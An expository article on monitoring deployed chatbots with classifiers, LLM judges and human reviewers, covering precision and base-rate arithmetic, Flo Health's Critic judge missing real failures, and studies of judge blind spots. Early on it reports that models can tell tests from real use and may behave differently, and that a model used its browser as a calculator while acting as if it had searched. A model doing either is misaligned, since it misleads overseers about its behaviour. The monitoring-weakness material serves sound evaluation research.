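# Combining automated evaluators with human review to monitor deployed language models

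## What is checked after release, and how a check is scored

Companies that run chatbots keep checking the replies after release. These chatbots use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. People do some of the checking by reading conversations and marking the replies that fail, such as a wrong drug dose or a cheerful answer to someone in danger. Software does most of it, because a popular chatbot produces far more text than any staff could read. An automated evaluator is a program that scores or marks a model's outputs without a person reading them, and a flag is its mark that an output may be a failure.

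### Why companies keep checking a model they have tested

Developers also test their models before release, often at length. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that this is not enough. The tests mostly take place in controlled settings, whereas a released system receives unscripted requests, and a model can answer the same request differently each time. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) adds that any set of tests is finite while the population of users keeps changing.

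In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much test results can differ from real use. They criticise the usual tests for covering too few of the ways people use a model, and for relying on prompts written or picked because they were likely to cause trouble. The failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary traffic. Models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of tests, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

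As a remedy, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The failure rates in these simulated conversations tracked the rates after release fairly well across several models (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and the real set-up, which better engineering might remove. Rare failures are harder to address, because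 a simulation of a million conversations will probably not contain a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Companies also change the product after release by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Even a small edit can lower quality. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that told the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers investigating user complaints then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

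A change in an automated evaluator can change a check's score even when the replies are no better or worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. A supplier upgraded the language model inside one of the company's evaluators, and the share of replies that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The replies were no worse than before, but the team had to spend time investigating to establish that.

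### The kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a rule-based program, which applies a fixed test and always gives the same answer for the same input. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one that Anthropic uses on images people upload to its chatbot, Claude. The program computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each image and compares it with a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material. This check is cheap to run, but it can only find material that is already in the database.

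A classifier sorts messages into categories such as "risk" and "no risk", usually after training on correctly labeled examples. A spam filter is a familiar example. Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear security to build a classifier that separates conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Classifiers tend to be small and fast. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of AI agents that report success on tasks they have not completed, reports that its classifier takes 1.19 milliseconds per check, compared with about 4,000 for a call to a large language model. The industry uses the term loosely, though, and Anthropic also calls versions of Claude "classifiers" when it has prompted or trained them to detect violations.

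An automated evaluator that is itself a language model is called a judge. The developer gives it the output and a rubric, a written description of what counts as good or bad, and the judge returns a score or a label, often with an explanation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies that used judges on medical text, for purposes ranging from scoring clinical notes to labelling answers as safe or unsafe. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that rated summaries of patients' records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with around ten minutes for a physician, and its scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores. No fixed rule could do that job, because there is no list of all the ways a summary can leave out something important.

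In human review, people such as clinicians, other experts or trained contractors read the outputs. ChatGPT, for example, lets an adult user name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an automated system flags the conversation, a small team of specially trained people reviews it, and OpenAI alerts that person only if the reviewers also judge the risk to be serious. The company aims to finish each review in under an hour.

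### Checks during the conversation and checks afterwards

A live check runs while the user is waiting and can change what the user receives. If a classifier at Anthropic detects what looks like an attempt to write malicious software, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. A false flag obstructs a user with a legitimate request, and a miss lets a harmful reply through. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

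A check made after a reply is sent works on stored conversations. It comes too late for the person who received a bad reply, but the company can use the results to rewrite a prompt, retrain the model or hold back a new version. Such a check can also use slower methods and look for patterns across many conversations. MagicSchool runs its live and later checks separately. Its live moderation alerts teachers when a student types something worrying, while a second system has judges assess sampled replies and sends the flags to analysts.

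The errors a company can tolerate depend on the setting. In MagicSchool's second system, most evaluators run the same judge several times on a reply and send it to the analysts' main queue only if every run fails it. This spares the analysts many false alarms, but a bad reply stays out of that queue if even one run passes it. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this tradeoff for work that informs product decisions but say it would be wrong for front-line moderation.

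### Recall, precision, specificity and base rate

Suppose that a chatbot has held 100,000 conversations, and that 200 of them contain a failure which a careful reader would recognise. The base rate of failure, meaning how common real failures are among all outputs, is then 0.2%. The company runs an automated evaluator with a recall of 90%, so it flags 90% of the real failures. Its specificity is 99%, so it leaves 99% of the acceptable conversations unflagged. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity". The evaluator sorts the conversations like this:

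| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a failure | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

Someone who reads the 1,178 flagged conversations will find a failure in 180 of them. That share, about 15%, is the evaluator's precision, or "positive predictive value" in medicine. It is low because the two error rates apply to groups of very different size. The evaluator errs on only 1% of the acceptable conversations, but there are 99,800 of those, and 1% of 99,800 is more than five times as large as 90% of 200. In general,

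precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the evaluator. With recall and specificity held at 90% and 99%, it changes with the base rate as follows:

| Failures per 100,000 | Failures flagged | Acceptable conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |
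| 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 200 | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |

The lower rows are the realistic ones for serious harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. An evaluator as good as the one in the example would find 45 of these messages and raise about 1,000 false flags. Replies that mishandle such messages must be rarer still, since the model answers many of these messages properly. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

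Accuracy does not show any of this. The evaluator in the example labels 180 failures and 98,802 acceptable conversations correctly, so it is 99% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would have a recall of zero but be 99.8% accurate, because it would be right about all 99,800 acceptable conversations. It would also agree with a perfect human reader 99.8% of the time, so agreement with human ratings has the same defect when almost everything is acceptable. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, complain that the reliability of judges is nearly always reported as agreement and hardly ever as recall. To measure recall for the judge in a food-ordering assistant, they had to compare its labels with a complete human reading of the transcripts.

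MagicSchool ran into the precision problem when it applied its 21 evaluators to 2,482 artificial test cases. Only 24 of the resulting 4,002 flags were right, a precision of 0.6%. The cases were deliberately awkward, so the figure does not describe live traffic. But Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from it, consistent with the arithmetic above, that once a product is mature and real failures are rare, even a 1% false-flag rate produces far more false flags than there are real failures.

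A company can trade recall for precision, or the reverse. Many evaluators produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more failures but raises more false alarms. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the classifier caught 51% of the false reports of success when the cut-off let it flag 5% of cases, and 72% when it could flag 10%. At the second setting, half of its flags were right, compared with 15% in the example, but these figures imply that about 7% of the cases in that test were failures. With the same recall and specificity at a base rate of 0.2%, fewer than 3% of the classifier's flags would be right.

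For the same reason, high scores on a small test can be misleading. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, in a test on several hundred synthetic prompts, the nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false flags. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable prompts would still make no errors on 300 of them about one time in twenty, so a test of that size cannot show whether specificity is 99% or much higher. The classifier did raise false flags in real traffic, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further automated step, which reviewed the flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news.

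### What the flags leave out

Ordinary review reveals the evaluator's false alarms but not the failures it misses. Whoever reads the 1,178 flagged conversations learns that 998 of them were acceptable. The 20 missed failures are among the 98,822 unflagged conversations, roughly one in 4,900, and nobody has a reason to open those. A team that reads only what its evaluator flags can therefore measure precision exactly but cannot estimate recall. MagicSchool's figures have this gap. Its retuned evaluators caught all 570 severe failures that the team had constructed to test them, but Rohlfs and colleagues note that this does not estimate recall over all failures in production.

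A clinician who reads flagged conversations finds a failure in about one of every seven, while one who reads at random finds one in 500, so companies with limited review budgets may be tempted to read only flagged conversations and accept the failures the evaluator misses. If a company can't trust one automated evaluator to choose what people read, it could add a second evaluator or have people read some conversations that no evaluator flagged. Genovese and colleagues conclude from the medical literature that judges should support human reviewers and not replace them, and Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view from their ordering assistant. Neither group settles how much people should read, or which conversations. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among practitioners' open questions. Some of the most direct evidence on whether one evaluator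 is enough comes from Flo Health, a women's health company, where a judge that had passed its tests missed failures in real conversations.

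## A critic model that passed its tests and missed failures in real conversations

Flo Health, which makes a women's health app, built a chatbot called Expert to answer questions from women following the app's programme on sexual well-being. It also built a judge called the Critic to pick out Expert's bad answers for clinicians to read. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built and tested both, ending with a trial release to real users. The Critic passed the team's own test with a recall of nearly 96%. In the trial release, clinicians found failures that the Critic had not consistently flagged, and the team dropped its plan to read mainly what the Critic flagged.

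### How Flo built the chatbot and the Critic

The group that planned the product had 28 members, including four clinicians and eight data scientists and engineers. To keep the risk low, they chose sexual well-being, which they judged less dangerous than topics such as pregnancy, and limited Expert to education. It was not supposed to diagnose, judge how urgently someone needed care, or advise in an emergency. Users could open it only after they had engaged with the programme's own material, so that it would mostly reinforce what they had already seen. These choices probably left fewer serious failures for any evaluator to find.

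Expert's system prompt contained 28 medical rules and 16 product rules, each with examples of good and bad answers and the reasons for the labels. Under one medical rule, Expert must respond to questions about symptoms and conditions outside the programme by explaining that it can discuss only the programme's topics and suggesting a healthcare provider. The sample question is how doctors diagnose endometriosis, and the bad answer explains that diagnosis can take a long time and that the standard method is laparoscopy, a form of keyhole surgery. The team labelled this answer bad because it strayed outside the programme, regardless of whether the medical information was correct. A product rule requires every answer to end with a follow-up question, and the question in its bad example offers a workshop unrelated to the programme.

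The Critic worked from the same 44 rules but ran on a different language model, because the team thought a judge built on Expert's own model might miss the same problems Expert did. Its first job was to help improve the rules by pointing out conflicts and redundancies that people had trouble spotting. The medical and product teams reviewed its proposed changes before adopting any. Its second job was to flag bad answers. Flo expected more conversations than its staff could read, so the team wanted to know whether clinicians could concentrate on the flagged ones.

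### The test that the Critic passed

The medical and product teams tested the Critic on synthetic cases. For each rule they wrote three pairs of answers, 132 pairs in total, each with a good answer, a bad answer and written reasons. The team trained the Critic on two of the three pairs and used the third for Expert.

The teams required precision above 80% and recall of at least 90%. They knew of no published benchmark for a comparable system and set both figures by judgement. The Critic reached precision of 84.16% and recall of 95.76%.

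The article's main text does not give the number of answers behind these percentages. They cannot come from a single pass over the 132 bad answers, since catching 126 would give 95.45% and catching 127 would give 96.21%. The team must have used other cases or repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how firmly the test established the Critic's recall.

Other developers test judges in a similar way. *SIT-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating conversational agents such as AI tutors, validates its judges on synthetic "golden" dialogues with responses that experts have confirmed as correct or incorrect. The method is attractive because the team knows the right label for every answer in advance and can include dangers that real users rarely bring up.

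### From written cases to real users

After testing the Critic, the team tested Expert. Staff wrote 341 test cases of up to three user messages each, and Expert produced 820 replies to them. The Critic marked each reply as a pass or a fail, and clinicians judged accuracy and safety. They counted a reply as inaccurate if it was factually wrong, incoherent, incomplete or irrelevant, and they rated unsafe replies by how much harm they could do. The team revised the rules and tested again until Expert met the thresholds, so the final figures come from cases the team had already used to revise the rules.

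Five doctors then tried to make Expert fail. Four of them did not know how the team had developed the chatbot or what the other doctors were doing. Each ran up to 20 cases, half typical conversations and half designed to expose weaknesses. They found that Expert sometimes overgeneralised about complicated relationships, failed to state uncertainty, or gave too little weight to professional help in borderline situations. The team changed the rules again.

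Finally, Flo released Expert to about 3% of eligible users in the programme. Each day, reviewers checked every response, until they had covered 5,000. The table compares what clinicians found at each stage.

| | Written test cases | Doctors' stress tests | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number assessed | 820 | 360 | 5,195 |
| Clinically inaccurate | 8 (1.0%) | 6 (1.7%) | 47 (0.9%) |
| Potential for bias | 0 | 0 | 2 |
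| Potentially major harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potentially considerable harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Potentially significant harm | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Potentially minor harm | 5 | 3 | 11 |

McGee and colleagues write that they reviewed 5,000 responses from 5,195 dialogues, although each dialogue should contain at least one response. They calculate percentages from the 5,195 dialogues, so the 47 inaccurate ones make up 0.90%. Dividing by 5,000 would give 0.94%, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Most of the 47 involved small factual errors, oversimplified explanations or a lack of clarity.

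Clinicians judged none of the real answers likely to cause major harm. Flo had set a limit of 0.02% for such answers, or one in 5,000, and the trial was too small to show that Expert met it. If the true rate were one in 1,700, about three times the limit, a sample of 5,195 would still contain no such answer roughly 5% of the time.

The team had planned, after the first 5,000 responses, to read mainly dialogues that the Critic flagged, that users complained about, or that involved rules Expert often broke. But when they compared the Critic's flags with the clinicians' judgements, they found that the Critic had not consistently detected some inaccurate or potentially unsafe answers. McGee and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on the Critic alone to choose what to read, and clinicians' own reading remained central. The study ended before any wider release.

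The Expert chatbot was inaccurate about as often with real users as in the synthetic test cases. The tests therefore predicted its failure rate fairly well, but they were a poor guide to how reliably the Critic would detect those failures.

### Why the test result did not carry over

Even with the same error rates as in the test, the Critic would have been less precise in real use, because bad answers were much rarer there. Half of the answers the teams wrote were bad. If the test kept that proportion, a recall of 95.76% and a precision of 84.16% imply that the Critic wrongly flagged about 18% of the good answers. Only 47 of the 5,195 real dialogues were inaccurate. At the same error rates, the Critic would have flagged 45 of those and about 930 of the others, so fewer than 5% of its flags would have pointed to an inaccurate dialogue. This estimate is rough, partly because the Critic also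 checked product rules, and some of those 930 flags might have been right about a missing follow-up question. But a precision threshold of 80% on a test where half the answers are bad is a poor guide to how many false alarms clinicians would have to read.

Recall does not depend on the base rate, so the missed failures need a different explanation. One likely cause is that the test measured how well the Critic spotted broken rules, while the clinicians judged answers by a broader medical standard. The teams wrote each bad answer to break a particular rule, and the Critic had been trained on other breaches of the same rule. The clinicians drew on evidence-based guidance in women's health and asked, among other things, whether an answer left out something important. An answer that oversimplifies how a contraceptive works could still comply with both of the rules described above, by staying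 within the programme and ending with a suitable question. Some of the other 42 rules may cover such errors, but a list of rules is unlikely to include every way an explanation can mislead.

The Critic also applies the same rules that Expert follows. When a rule is missing or badly worded, Expert can follow its instructions and still give a poor answer, and the Critic will pass it. Running the Critic on a different model doesn't fix this. The doctors' stress tests probably turned up some examples. The team changed the rules in response to Expert not stating its uncertainty, which suggests that the rules the Critic had been enforcing were inadequate on that point. McGee and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the two models share blind spots, even though they used different models as a precaution.

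The order of the work may also have contributed. The team kept changing the rules after the Critic had passed its test. McGee and colleagues say that changes to Expert's rules require the team to validate the Critic again, but their main text reports only one set of scores for it. The rounds of testing also removed many of the failures that the written cases, the doctors and the Critic could find, so those that remained at release were likely to be harder to detect than the ones the team began with.

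Flo did not test these explanations separately, and the main text does not describe the individual answers the Critic missed, so readers cannot tell from the article how much each cause mattered.

### Planted and natural errors in other fields

Two experiments outside health give a more direct comparison, because each ran the same evaluator on errors that researchers had planted and on errors that a model had made by itself. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Forty-two of the designs had two faulty versions. One contained a mistake that a language model had made while trying to write the design, and the other was correct code with a small fault deliberately added, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed the model's own bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504.

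Mahmud suggests that a planted fault is easier to see because it changes one visible symbol, while a language model's own mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. Something similar could be true of a health chatbot, whose errors appear in fluent and mostly sensible text. The reviewers missed three times as many natural bugs as planted ones, but they still caught 94% of the natural ones. The experiment supports the idea that tests with planted errors overstate how well an evaluator detects real ones, but it doesn't imply that every evaluator will do badly on them.

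Faulty labels can exaggerate the number of misses. Six designs in Mahmud's original collection had sound logic and failed their tests only because of how the simulator ran them. Before Mahmud removed them, those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed.

The gap was much wider in a commercial system that answers questions from databases. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), Venkat and Anjali tested the score that their company's system uses to decide whether to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. Fixed rules covered four kinds, such as a query that refers to a nonexistent table, and the system withheld every example. A judge covered the other four, and the system withheld between 70% and 90% of those. But of the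 410 wrong answers that the model had produced on its own, the system withheld only 43.7%.

Even that figure overstates how well the system worked, because it also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. These rates imply that about 31% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 27% of all answers, so withholding barely separated good answers from bad. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because both researchers work for the company and another language model decided which answers were correct. The cause they describe closely resembles Flo's situation. The checks were designed to catch errors that the researchers had planted, and the model rarely made the kinds that the checks caught best. On these databases, for example, it seldom invented a table. It more typically wrote a valid query that used the wrong column or definition and answered a different question from the one the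 user asked. Venkat and Anjali recommend that anyone who reports results on planted errors also report detection of real errors alongside them.

A team could try to narrow the gap by making its synthetic conversations more realistic, but it might struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) compares 50 real conversations between doctors and patients with 50 synthetic ones. Human experts gave the real conversations average scores of 9.67 to 10 on the qualities they rated, and the synthetic ones 7.51 to 8.49. An automated judge using DeepSeek-v2 hardly distinguished the two groups, giving the real conversations 8.78 to 9.18 and the synthetic ones 8.40 to 9.06. The comparison is small and uses a single automated judge, but it suggests that people who know real consultations should check whether test conversations resemble them.

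### What Flo's trial leaves open

Flo's clinicians reviewed the first 5,000 responses whether or not the Critic had flagged them, so the company could calculate the Critic's recall on real conversations. The main text gives neither the recall nor the number of failures the Critic missed. By contrast, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, compares its judge with clinicians' blinded labels on real conversations.

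McGee and colleagues write only that the Critic did not consistently detect "some" failures, without saying how many of the 47 inaccurate dialogues it missed. Even if it had matched its test recall of 95.76%, it would have missed about two. "Some" could mean a few more than that or most of the 47. The decision to drop the plan suggests a serious shortfall, although a cautious health company might reasonably do the same after a handful of potentially unsafe answers. A full count would still leave much uncertainty, because 47 failures are not many. If the Critic had caught 38 of them, or 81%, its true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between about 67% and 90%.

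The clinicians' judgements were also the standard for both Expert and the Critic, and the main text does not report how often clinicians agreed with one another. An error that both the clinicians and the Critic missed would not appear in the results.

Seven of the nine authors work for Flo, the other two consult for it, and eight hold equity in the company. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the low failure rate, which Flo measured itself and which reflects well on its product. They are less of a reason to doubt the finding about the Critic, since Flo gained nothing obvious by reporting that its monitoring tool had fallen short.

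The trial also covered only one judge, in one app, with users who had chosen to follow a sexual well-being programme. A different model, or a Critic trained on real dialogues, might have performed better. The result is good evidence that a team cannot assume a judge's recall on synthetic cases will hold in real use, but much weaker evidence about judges in general.

McGee and colleagues recommend using several evaluation mechanisms that are more independent of one another, such as additional critic models, and adding real dialogues to the synthetic tests. They also suggest that clinicians give priority to conversations in which the user's question is risky, instead of relying only on flags triggered by the reply. If Expert had gone into routine use, the team would have added a weekly random audit of up to 50 dialogues. The trial tested none of these proposals, so its results don't show how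 many of the missed failures a second critic would have caught. A second critic that used the same 44 rules would probably have missed some of the same answers, for the reasons above.

Flo has since described using many more judges for a different purpose, to train a women's health assistant on synthetic data. *Doubling Medical Safety*, a Databricks conference abstract whose listed speakers include the study's last author, András Meczner, describes 60 judges, 52 for medical safety and eight for usefulness. According to the abstract, the new assistant complied with safety requirements twice as well as the previous version. Flo had its experts design judges instead of labelling conversations because expert labelling was too expensive and the company could not use real user data. Flo discovered the Critic's misses by comparing its results with those of clinicians who read real dialogues, and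 the abstract reports no such comparison for the 60 judges.

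## Which failures automated evaluators miss, and why

Flo's trial did not establish why its Critic missed failures, but other researchers have run experiments that isolate particular causes. They have given judges a reply without the documents needed to check it, deleted facts from a text to test whether a judge would detect the omission, and asked judges to score answers that experts had already rejected. The causes matter because they need different fixes. For example, supplying documents will not help a judge that already has them and still passes a bad answer.

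### Evidence the judge does not have

Someone asked a question-answering system how much it usually costs to add a second storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave this reply to an automated judge without the passages, and the judge found no error in any of three runs. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the reply and cited the range. The reply is fluent and cautious, so a reader without the passage has no reason to doubt it.

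Kumar and colleagues ran the same comparison on several public collections of model outputs, changing only what the judge received. In one collection, people had marked sentences from news summaries as accurate or inaccurate. Without the original article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the inaccurate sentences but also 80% of the accurate ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the inaccurate sentences and 31% of the accurate ones.

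A judge that lacks evidence can therefore have high recall because it flags nearly everything. Trying to reduce these false alarms may make it miss real errors. On a second collection, in which answers were based on retrieved passages, the researchers added a check for contradictions within the answer. False flags fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall fell from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the passages but not the rest of the answer.

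The recall figures for that second collection are uncertain. The judge described errors in its own words, and a program decided whether each description matched an error that people had marked. Access to the passages raised recall from 65% to 91% under one matching method but lowered it from 95% to 92% under another. On the news summaries, the two methods agreed much more closely that the article helped the judge separate accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

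Many companies keep a reference answer for each test question, but giving it to the judge can make the judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct, human-written summary beside the news article, the share of accurate sentences wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. They think the judge treated accurate sentences as unsupported when the reference summary left them out. On questions with only one right answer, a reference improved the judge's results. When the judge was given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its recall, although false flags rose a little.

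In a deployed chatbot, the missing evidence might be the system prompt, a company policy or the result of a tool call. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge templates have no place for any of these. A judge that receives only the user's question and the reply cannot detect whether the reply broke an instruction in the system prompt.

### When software acts on the flags

A false flag wastes some of a human reviewer's time. Some systems instead send the judge's complaints back to the chatbot's model, which rewrites the answer without human involvement. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements, such as length or format, could be checked by a program. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using complaints from Gemini 2.5 Flash, they met only 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise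 without giving them any complaints, the responses met 87%.

When given the complaints, the models fixed almost as many requirements as when they were only told to revise (90 versus 98), but the complaints caused them to break many more that they had already met (331 versus 56).

The judge in this experiment was given only the response and not the instruction, which is less than most deployed judges are given. The researchers therefore ran a more realistic test on 300 responses, giving the judge the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if those were in a system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points. A judge with the full instruction did no clear harm, but its result of 88% was barely better than the 87% from simply telling the model to revise.

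When the model had to answer questions from a source, complaints from a judge that couldn't see the source lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points. A bare instruction to revise lowered it by 3.0 points, so most of the loss may have come from revising at all. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the precision of the complaints determines whether acting on them helps. Their data are consistent with this, but they arrived at the explanation after their original prediction for the instruction-following test failed.

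### Information that the answer leaves out

A judge can miss an omission even when it has all the relevant evidence. Fox, Markham and colleagues studied judges that check clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A common failure of this software is leaving out something the patient said or the doctor found. The judge receives both the transcript and the note, so in principle it can compare them.

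To create notes with known omissions, the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, revised a note to include all the important ones, and then deleted one. They made other faulty notes by adding or altering a fact. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the intact version, counting a tie as half, so a judge that guessed would score 0.5. Eight versions of a judge built on a GPT-family model scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

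The judges did worse still without an intact version of the note for comparison, which a company checking real notes would not have. One judge, which checked only whether the note's statements were supported, flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the complete notes. When the researchers told it to check for missing information as well, it flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission and 31.8% of the complete ones. The added instruction hardly improved the judge's ability to tell the two kinds of notes apart.

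Fox and colleagues attribute this to the form of the task. The judge can check a false statement in a note against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to check, and the question "is anything missing?" gives no clue where to look.

To fix this, they replaced that question with many specific ones. The first step lists the facts in the transcript without using the note, and the second checks whether the note contains each fact. When the system flagged every note it found to be missing a critical fact, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods caught many more omissions than the original judges did at similar false-alarm rates, but still missed most of them.

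Both methods were especially poor at catching omissions when the note mentioned the deleted fact somewhere else. For example, a note might leave an examination finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The first method caught none of 57 such omissions, and the second caught four. Such omissions are arguably less serious, since a doctor who reads the whole note can often still find the information.

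The results on constructed notes did not carry over to real ones. Fox and colleagues applied the single prompt to 261 notes from commercial products. It flagged 85.1% of the notes in which an earlier audit had verified an omission, but also 44.2% of the notes the audit had cleared. After they reset the cut-off using the real notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, respectively. No clinician outside the research team has checked the judges' verdicts, so the exact rates are provisional. The difference between omissions and other errors is better supported, because it also appeared with a judge from a second company.

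People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed model-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the other errors, so they weren't noticeably worse at detecting missing information.

### Bad answers that the judge approves

Some automated judges approve a wrong answer even when they are given the correct one. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) had physicians score how well language models reasoned about rare diseases. They then had four automated judges score 142 outputs that the physicians had scored very low. Each judge received the full case, the scoring rubric, the model's complete output and the correct diagnosis.

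| Judge | Rejected outputs with a valid score | Outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 126 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 (100%) |

In one case a baby had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The model's reasoning mentioned signs of that condition, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage in the small intestine. The physicians gave the diagnosis no credit, while the automated judges gave it full marks. Ajmal and colleagues argue that the judges reward confident, well-organised reasoning even when the conclusion is wrong. When most of the diagnostic clues were removed from the cases, the physicians rated GPT-4o-mini's explanations much higher for communication than for diagnostic precision, with averages of 0.88 and 0.45 out of 1.

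HuatuoGPT, a model trained for medicine, approved every output it validly scored, so medical training evidently doesn't make a model a strict judge. But all four judges are small models, and three have only about eight billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT were also among the models under evaluation, so each may have judged some of its own work. Because the set contained only failures, the experiment measures recall but not precision, and a judge that flagged every output would have scored perfectly.

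Automated evaluators are also lenient on questions that have no single correct answer. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 100 mental-health professionals rated answers to 100 real questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had four answers, three from language models and one from an online therapist, and five professionals rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. Nine language models then rated the same answers by the same criteria. These judges systematically rated the model-written answers higher than the professionals did, and they overlooked safety concerns that the professionals had identified.

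The most common safety concern was medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. Such advice can be detailed and sympathetic, and readers may well find it helpful. The professionals gave Llama 3.3 the highest average rating for overall quality, 4.29 out of 5, but judged that 14% of its answers contained such advice, twice the rate for GPT-4. A judge that produces a single quality score could therefore rate an answer highly and miss the problem. The online therapists had the lowest quality rating and the highest rate of such advice, 17%, so the concern is not limited to language models.

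### High accuracy with many misses

When most answers are acceptable, an automated judge can miss nearly half of the bad ones and still appear accurate. Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that coach patients through preparing for a colonoscopy in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*. Language models played both the patient and the coach. Medical raters checked 252 of the coach's answers against a hospital's written instructions, and the researchers compared the raters' verdicts with those of four automated judges.

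GPT-5.1 agreed with the raters on 82.1% of the answers. But it missed almost half of the incorrect answers (recall 0.55), and more than half of the answers it flagged were correct (precision 0.45). These figures imply that about 40 of the 252 answers were incorrect, so a program that approved every answer would have been right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four judges, had an accuracy of 86.1% and a recall of 0.58.

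All the judges had the full preparation instructions, so a lack of information does not explain the errors they missed. Some may have been missed because they were omissions, the most frequent kind of error overall. Harmful omissions included failing to tell patients that they needed someone to drive them home. The researchers examined the errors that DeepSeek-R1 missed and found that a few involved timing or reasoning, but they found no clear pattern.

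Kaumenova and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1 as a safety filter. The system replaced each answer it flagged with advice to contact the clinic. The table gives the number of harmful answers before and after filtering.

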